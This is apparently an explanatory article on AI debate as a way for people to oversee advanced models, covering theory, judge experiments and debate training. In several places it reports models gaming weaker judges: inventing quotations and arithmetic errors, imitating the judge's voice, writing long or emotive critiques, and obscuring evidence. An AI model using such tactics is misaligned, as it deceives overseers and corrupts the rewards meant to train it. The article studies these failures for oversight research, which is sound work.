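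The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This works only if Bob can create problems that look like the real ones and that he already knows the answers to, and the post gives a counterexample in which he can't.

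### Putting odds on the parts

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short record and changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, never has to find the false one and only says how likely each part is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into smaller claims.
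3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. When a claim is small enough, human judgement settles it.

Alice earns rewards by catching Bob in an inconsistency. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 90 per cent, but his probabilities for its parts imply 50 per cent. On average, Alice gains 0.4 if she said 90 was too high, loses 0.4 if she said it was too low, and gets nothing if she said it was about right. In the last round, the human verdict replaces Bob's probabilities for the parts. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's first estimate, and the later rounds are zero-sum.

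Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because she now has to find a mistake herself, and hiding the error from Bob means hiding it from herself too.

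The guarantee depends on d, the number of levels of splitting, and on a number ρ that measures how fragile the argument is:

an honest Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's expected reward ≤ (share of her answers that are right)/ρ^(d+1) + a small error

The lower bound holds on almost all questions, whatever Bob does, if Alice knows the answers to all the parts and the argument is stable. The upper bound holds only on average across questions, and it requires Bob to argue well. Together, the bounds mean that Alice gets the most reward by answering correctly, and that a developer can tell from her average reward whether she usually does. They don't guarantee the right verdict in any single debate.

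Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If every part has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a ρ per cent chance of being wrong. A proof with twenty steps, all of them necessary, has ρ = 20. The claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. With three levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of at least 1/256 when ρ is 4, but only 1/160,000 when ρ is 20. Training takes more debates when the reward for honesty is smaller.

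Bob can defeat an argument by casting modest doubt on many of its parts, so Alice may lose even when her conclusion is true, if her only arguments for it are unstable. False conclusions don't benefit from this, since the upper bound doesn't require stability. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true answers. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from defining stability wrongly.

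The theorem proves that a good Bob exists and needn't be much larger than Alice. But the procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers, which the debate was supposed to find. Training would have to produce such a Bob some other way, and the proof doesn't show that it would. His size also grows steeply with the number of parts, by a factor of about a billion for ten parts, so each split has to be small. The result also depends on the human judging the last round correctly. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

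### Reading little and learning the judge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the Debate Query Complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide it correctly in the worst case. Their protocol needs 23 bits for a million-step calculation, and in general no protocol can do much better. Each bit the judge reads at most doubles the number of places it might look next, so twenty bits can lead to only about a million places. If the answer depends on all of a million bits of input, the judge therefore needs to read about twenty. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

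The judge in this theorem follows an exact rule known to both debaters, who have unlimited computing power. The protocol also relies on Bob to locate the error, which he can't do in the factoring debate. The result shows that checking a flaw can take very little computation once somebody has found it, but it doesn't bound the computation needed to find it. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for debaters with limited computing power, or for a language model as judge.

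Real debaters also have to learn what will convince the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this as a long series of questions. After each debate, the debaters see only the verdict, not the true answer. The paper measures success by how few wrong answers the first debater proposes over the whole series.

In their model, rewarding the challenger only for winning has a weakness. A challenger facing an irrefutable argument loses whatever it does, so if it tries only to limit its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including giving in every time. In one small example, a challenger that gives in lets a wrong answer keep winning, and on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, however long the series. If the challenger is instead penalised only for losses it could have avoided, the expected number of wrong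 answers over the whole series is at most 1.5.

Even this isn't always enough. In another example, two opposing debaters can get half the answers wrong, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of answering correctly, and getting models to have that goal is the original problem.

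Judging errors can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. Suppose the best cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. For some problems, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees correct answers except for k false ones, the number of extra mistakes stays much closer to k. The bound describes specially constructed problems, so it doesn't predict how well a language model would do, but it does mean there is no general guarantee that a nearly reliable judge will produce a nearly reliable debater.

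### What a failed search is worth

When a challenger finds no flaw in a conclusion, how much that tells us depends on how often it catches real flaws. Suppose half of a model's conclusions are wrong, and a challenger never invents a flaw but catches 90 per cent of the wrong conclusions. A conclusion that survives the challenge then has a 91 per cent chance of being right. If the challenger catches only 10 per cent, its report that it found nothing wrong reads the same, but the chance is 53 per cent, barely above the original 50 per cent.

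A challenger can point to the flaw in the review of four-day school weeks, which is that seven papers use one state's data. Suppose the model had instead made forty small choices about which results to count, each defensible, and most had favored the same conclusion. A challenger might rightly distrust that conclusion without being able to name a single wrong choice. It could still estimate how likely each choice is to be wrong, and how likely they are to be wrong together, as Bob does in prover-estimator debate. Those estimates can justify less confidence even when nobody has found a specific error, but they will also lower confidence in some true conclusions that rest on long chains of reasoning.

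A developer can measure a challenger's detection rate by hiding known errors in similar reviews and counting how many the challenger finds. The hidden errors have to resemble the model's real ones, but an error planted in one place is likely to be easier to find than one spread over forty choices.

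## When hearing both sides helps a judge

Experimenters plant errors to measure how good a challenger is. To test whether a debate helps the judge, they ask questions with known answers and compare how often judges answer correctly with and without a debate. The debaters in the experiments below are either people or models told to argue for a side but not trained to win.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

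Much of this work uses QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship, and a reader has to have followed the story to answer it. Experimenters keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, assign a debater to each, and limit the judge's access to the story.

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer in at most 500 characters and to pick up to three short extracts in support. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story, either on its own, with the extracts, or with both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help, and judges did best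 with the story and extracts only.

The two arguments in that experiment didn't answer each other, which may be why they didn't help the judges. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added replies and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges answered 74.8 per cent of questions correctly with only the story and extracts, and 72.2 per cent when they also had the arguments and replies. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

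Debaters are less useful to a judge who can read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judge verified quotations of up to 250 characters a turn, so each round revealed at most about 2 per cent of a typical story. Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared.

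In 46 per cent of the judges' mistakes in debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. More skilful debaters should do this less often. In 52 per cent of the judges' mistakes in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and this should become more common as consultants become more skilful.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this pattern with models. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that hadn't seen the story answered 48 per cent of questions correctly without help, 54 per cent after consultancy and 76 per cent after debate. Human judges answered 60, 78 and 88 per cent correctly. The model judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive,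 but less accurate as the consultants did.

That is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, at least when the judge can rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

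In these experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes debate look better by comparison. Suppose a model can answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and the judge believes whatever it argues. If the model chooses which answer to defend, the judge is right 90 times. If a coin toss decides whether the model defends the right answer or a wrong one, the judge is right about 50 times.

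The same loss doesn't occur in debate, because one of the two debaters always argues for the right answer, while in half of the consultancies the judge hears only an argument for the wrong one.

Michael and colleagues used the coin toss to simulate a worst case, in which people who can't tell true answers from false ones have trained a model merely to sound truthful. That case is worth testing, but the ten-point advantage they found is weak evidence of how much adding an opponent would help when the assistant is usually right.

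Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. They also let the consultant choose its answer, and the judge, a weaker model, was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent to argue for the other answer made the judge slightly less accurate when the first model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

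Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of a model's answers, right or wrong, and hearing an opponent lowers this to 85 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. If half the model's answers are right, the judge's accuracy rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If nine in ten are right, it falls from 82 to 80.5 per cent, because more of the additional answers the judge rejects are right than wrong.

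*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar trade-off when models judge claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Consultants could raise a judge's accuracy more than debate did, but a confident consultant arguing for the wrong answer lowered it sharply. Debate was safer, especially for the weaker judge.

A fairer comparison uses two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who never see each other's speeches. For the judge, this is the same as reading a debate in which each side speaks once. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate in both setups until training made the debaters different from the consultants. So with untrained models, the benefit of a debate with one speech per side comes entirely from hearing both cases.

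### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a story from the judge is an easy way to make the debaters better informed than the judge, but a supervisor of advanced AI may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study therefore covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images. The consultant's side was again set by a coin toss, and debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks.

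Debate compared less favourably with a judge working alone. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate helped the judge, but the judge was still less accurate than one who could read the article. On the other tasks, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. The researchers suspect that models judge debates poorly partly because they are mostly trained to answer questions directly.

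Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate works when nothing is hidden. Their judge sees a problem and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is right. The model that wrote the answer defends it. In a debate, a critic also says whether it agrees and why. The consultancy used for comparison has no critic, but the model still defends its own answer rather than one chosen by a coin toss, which removes the unfair advantage described above.

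The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Programs and exact solutions provide the ground truth for both.

Simple accuracy would have been a misleading score. If 70 answers out of 100 are right, a judge who accepts everything is 70 per cent accurate and has caught no errors. Elasky and colleagues instead calculate a score for each class of answer, the right ones and the wrong ones, and average the two:

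F1 = 2 × correctly labelled / (2 × correctly labelled + missed + wrongly included)

The judge who accepts everything scores 140/170, or 0.82, on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, for an average of 0.41.

They tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own working instead of relying on what the other models had written.

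| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate, in points | Judge did its own working, consultancy | Judge did its own working, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
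| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three pairs and had no measurable effect on two. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The gpt-oss pair still gained nothing from debate.

In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. If the verdicts are used as rewards, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer trains a model to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

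#### A critic who knows more than the judge

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They compared the critic's verdicts with those of a judge that had seen only the problem and the answer. In the successful pairs, the critic scored higher, and the judge came within three points of the critic's score after reading the criticism. Debate did not help in the gpt-oss pair, where the critic was slightly worse than the judge, or in the smaller Qwen pair, where it was only 0.7 points better.

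Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic could check answers better than the judge, since the judge was checking them too. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at solving the problems, but this wasn't enough for debate to help in two of them.

#### A judge who checks the criticism

The judge also has to test what the critic reports. Suppose the critic writes that a program fails on an empty list. The judge can check this by tracing what the program does with that input. A judge might instead note only that the critic has raised concerns about unusual inputs, then accept the answer anyway or reject it on the critic's word.

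The judges in the successful pairs nearly always did their own working. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs did less of it after seeing a critic's argument, apparently because they relied on the criticism instead of checking for themselves. The drop was largest for gpt-oss-20B, which did its own working in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy, 31 per cent after debate, and 16 per cent when it saw only the critic's opening view.

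Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairs also included the most capable models, so some other difference in ability may explain the result. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis supported by five cases, but a developer can easily test it before relying on a critic by having the critic and the judge mark the same answers separately and comparing their scores.

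#### One critique was enough

The critic's opening critique accounted for the whole gain. Judges who read only the answer and this critique reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate, so the benefit of a critic didn't come simply from using more computing power.

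Khan and colleagues had found something similar with hidden stories. Their model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate with more rounds. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, although it let them steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

A reply adds little in a dispute about a program, because once the critic has named an input that breaks it, the judge can try that input, and nothing the proposer writes will change the result. When the dispute is about evidence, a reply may help more by directing the judge to something it hadn't thought to check. For example, the defender might reply that some of the school studies had adjusted for the earlier improvement. Experiments on programs and puzzles don't show whether replies like this are worth having.

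### What debate did for people with mistaken beliefs

The participants in the study by Carro and colleagues had no documents to read, only their own impressions of ten technologies, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them but gave up because they weren't viable. The person then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and chose again.

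The study collected 507 human judgments under five conditions, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate comes from 92 of them. Before the debate 38 people were right, and afterwards 53 were, because 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than after debate.

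The groups were small and began with different accuracy. Before reading the debate, people in the debate group did worse than guessing, so some of their gain could be recovery from an unlucky start. However, 19 of the 23 people who switched answers moved to the right one, and only 13 or 14 would have done so if they had switched at random. The result is good evidence that debate moved people towards the right answer, but weaker evidence that it left them well informed, because their final accuracy was 57.6 per cent and guessing would give 50 per cent.

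Debate most helped people who began with a false belief about the technology in general, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20 to 44 per cent, but more than half still chose the wrong statement.

Combining judges helped further. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent afterwards. Discussion among the judges made them more confident but did not make them any more accurate than they were after reading the debate.

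People also gained from debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, though by less, and from a higher starting point.

#### Mixed results for model judges

Model judges that read the same debates had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which may be due to chance, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

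The stronger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information. To create more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each technology. Debate then reinforced whatever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been assigned. Its accuracy rose slightly when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4 to 20 per cent when the assigned belief was false.

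A model told to stay in character, but also to change its mind if the arguments are good enough, isn't much like a mistaken person, and some of the results may reflect how each model reconciled those instructions. The paper's title, that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, is broader than its evidence, because some models improved while others got worse. A developer who wants to use one as a judge therefore has to test that particular model.

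### Judges respond to style

Judges also react to how arguments are written. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a Brown University study by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a short detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical style meant to exploit a known bias in human judgment. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The uncertainty range is wide, about 3 to 14 points.

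This effect is nearly as large as the ten-point advantage of debate over consultancy for human judges in the hidden-story experiments. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and the researchers had screened the debates for their ability to sway model judges, so an ordinary debate would probably show a smaller effect. They also told the debaters which style to use, so the result doesn't show whether models would learn such habits if they were trained with a reward for winning.

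Most participants didn't notice which side was using the style. The 88 who correctly identified that side picked it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Having an opponent didn't cancel the effect, perhaps because an opponent who rebuts the facts doesn't address the style.

Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this gap, because the study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may simply have been easier. Khan and colleagues, who varied the position of the answers, found little sign that position affected people reading debates.

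Their model judges, however, favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, and could reverse a verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict with more than 98 per cent confidence both times. Experimenters can reduce these errors by capping the length of speeches and running each debate in both orders, but there is no such simple way to stop a persuasive tone from swaying the judge.

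In the detective study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who relied on things like motive and opportunity. Directing judges towards physical evidence might therefore help. But careful readers may have been more likely both to mention physical evidence and to find the culprit, in which case telling everyone else to look at it would help less.

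### Does debate only deliver missing evidence?

Argument may have had little to do with most of the positive results. In the hidden-story experiments, the debaters supplied passages that the judge needed from a text. Any other method of finding the right passages might have worked as well.

In the most direct test of this, Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4-Turbo judge the debaters' quotations alone, their arguments alone, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding the arguments to the quotations mainly helped the side that was wrong. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, too, extracts made people more accurate and arguments did not.

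A more capable judge doesn't make up for a missing source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well three models found errors in answers based on a source, with and without the source in front of them. The models flagged between 73 and 80 per cent of the text of an error-free answer as wrong when they couldn't see the source, and between 25 and 57 per cent when they could. On a separate set of 1,100 claims, using a more capable judge made almost no difference while the source was hidden. An answer can contradict its source and still be consistent with itself, and a judge can't find that kind of error by reading the answer alone, however carefully.

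For questions about stories, then, the sceptic is largely right, but debate may still improve the search for relevant passages. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no reason to quote the passage that refutes it, while an opponent does. Debate therefore gives the judge quotations from both sides, even if the judge would do better to ignore the rest of what the debaters write.

The explanation fits the programming and puzzle results less well. Elasky and colleagues' judges already had the whole problem and the whole answer, but three of the five still improved. A critic who names an input that breaks a program saves the judge from searching thousands of possible inputs for it, even though the judge could have worked it out alone. OpenAI's theory predicts this benefit, because the judge checks a single point that an opponent has picked out.

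The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues are harder to classify. They lacked facts, and the debaters supplied some, but so did the consultant, whose listeners didn't improve. Half of the consultant's listeners heard only the case for the false statement. The judges were also told not to look anything up, so they could compare accounts but not verify them. This may be why they ended up further from the truth than people who could read verified quotations, though the questions also differed.

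Debate helped most when it gave the judge something it lacked and could check, either a passage from a story the judge couldn't read or the exact place where an answer it could see went wrong. For the review of the four-day school week, that could be quotations showing where the overlapping studies got their data. An experiment on research reviews would therefore need one group of judges who get the quotations without the argument, to separate the effect of the critic's argument from the effect of finding the quotations.

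## Training models to win debates

In the experiments described so far, the debaters were instructed to argue, but winning or losing did not change them. Debate training updates the models to favour the arguments that won. This rewards the critic for finding flaws that the judge accepts and penalises the author of the answer for leaving them in. A prompt asking for criticism does not create these incentives, because the model stays the same whether or not its critique persuades anyone.

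The critic also changes what the author learns. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 95 per cent of the author's right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. A right answer earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.90, so correctness hardly affects the reward. If a critic's objections lower these rates to 90 and 30 per cent, the difference grows from 0.05 to 0.60, and training pushes the author much harder towards right answers. But the critic's reward depends on the judge's vote, not on whether the objection is true. If the critic can defeat right answers as easily as wrong ones, the difference disappears.

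### An early attempt with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first work to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama3-8B, to argue about stories the judge hadn't read. They rewarded it only for persuading the judge, but the judge's accuracy still rose by four percentage points. Accuracy didn't improve when they trained consultants to persuade the same judge with no opponent.

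After training, the debaters' speeches contained nearly twice as many quoted words. The consultants became repetitive, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in their second speeches had appeared in their first. Debaters that did well with the judge used in training also did well with a different one. This was much less true of consultants, which suggests that they had learned the training judge's weaknesses.

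Rebuttal seemed to contribute little, since judges were right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent after reading a separate consultant's argument for each side. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment couldn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this in 2026 on problems similar to those of a difficult American school mathematics contest. A single model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice and Bob:

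1. Alice reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and exceeding it costs him reward.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It votes eight times independently.
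4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
5. An update adjusts the model that plays both roles. About half of each batch trains it as Alice and half as Bob, while the judge stays frozen.

The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

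They compared debate with two kinds of training without a critic. In the baseline, the same judge read only Alice's solution. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held |
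| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-alone baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran the baseline three times, debate four times and the answer-key condition once.

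#### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

Only someone with an answer key could have found those peaks. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so a developer who saw only the reward would not have known to stop at the peak of 72.6 per cent. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, so training for too long did little harm. This matters most for tasks such as summarising long documents, where nobody has an answer key and debate would be most useful.

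Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, while TN and FN count the wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 answers out of 100 are right, and the judge accepts 65 of them along with 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is then 0.63. If the model learns to fool the judge, and the judge now accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, its acceptance rate rises from 75 to 96 per cent but its MCC falls to 0.20. The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

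The transcripts show the same difference. In the baseline, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice imitated the judge's voice, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Under debate she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the judge went through her solution and Bob's critique step by step.

Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which often convinced the judge. He also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers, but this seldom won him a majority of the votes.

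Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic failed. When it compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

The tricks also transfer easily to new problems. Rewards on training problems and new problems differed much less when they came from a judge than when they came from an answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a model could learn habits from a few exploitable problems in a large training set and use them everywhere.

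### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

Rebuttals helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the normal judge. To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The weakened judge stayed most reliable in debates with a rebuttal, followed by debates without one and then the baseline. A model trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

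Training can evidently improve the answers without making the debate honest or pleasant to read. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem. Alice's rebuttals were full of capital letters, bold text and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

In another set of runs, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised her accuracy to about the same peak as with normal instructions. Accuracy also recovered in the baseline, so the recovery doesn't require a critic. Debate still reached a higher peak and kept the judge more reliable.

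The researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. Bob invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted them. Alice's accuracy improved about as much as with a normally instructed Bob, even though the judge became less reliable. But overriding an instruction is a mild test, and it doesn't show that debate would remove a harmful goal a model had acquired in earlier training.

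### When the critic hacks the judge

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text.

A 150-word limit prevented this, but it also restricts honest critics. Bob could name seven school studies that use one state's data within 150 words, but he would struggle to explain how forty defensible choices had together biased a conclusion.

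A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, had a more troubling result. Its researchers trained the open model Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The author's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct first, then attack it in the last turn.

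The author's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because the author learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts 30 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones still rewards right answers six times as often. That may be enough to train an author, but a user who relied on the judge's verdicts would reject 70 per cent of the right answers.

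The two setups differ in several ways. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The Gemini model had more to learn about both solving the problems and criticising solutions. The Qwen critic could also write several times as much as Bob, so the lack of a tight word limit may have contributed. Bob also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main experiment, so having the last word can't be the whole explanation.

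### Does the critic need training too?

Developers could avoid training two opponents at once, which is difficult, if an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this by selecting among responses instead of training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers imitated training the author by drawing solutions at random and keeping the one the judge rated highest. With ten draws, the judge's favourite of the 50 solutions has an 18 per cent chance of being kept, compared with 2 per cent with one draw. The researchers imitated training the critic by keeping the most damaging of several critiques.

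On the programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on average in any of the three areas. A follow-up comment on the study suggests that much of the benefit of sampling extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them, not from finding the strongest one.

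Arcadia Alignment considers the result inconclusive. Its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, and the problems may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input that made the program fail.

In one of these cases, a program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. For three points in a line, starting in the middle, its formula gives 6. A weak critique gave the same figure and so found no error in this case, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59 per cent. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting to the other takes four more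 on average. The judge rewarded the stronger critique for correctly concluding that the program failed, even though its calculation was also wrong.

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the author. The two findings may be compatible. Selection can choose only among responses a model already writes, and it starts over on each problem. In training, an author can gradually learn a trick that works against a fixed critic on every problem. Arcadia Alignment's debaters also had no private reasoning, and its judge answered with a single word.

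The evidence for training the critic is stronger when something more reliable than a persuadable judge checks its claims. In *RLAC* (2025), one model writes a short biography and a critic names one fact in it that is probably wrong. A separate program checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so the critic gains nothing from a persuasive but false objection.

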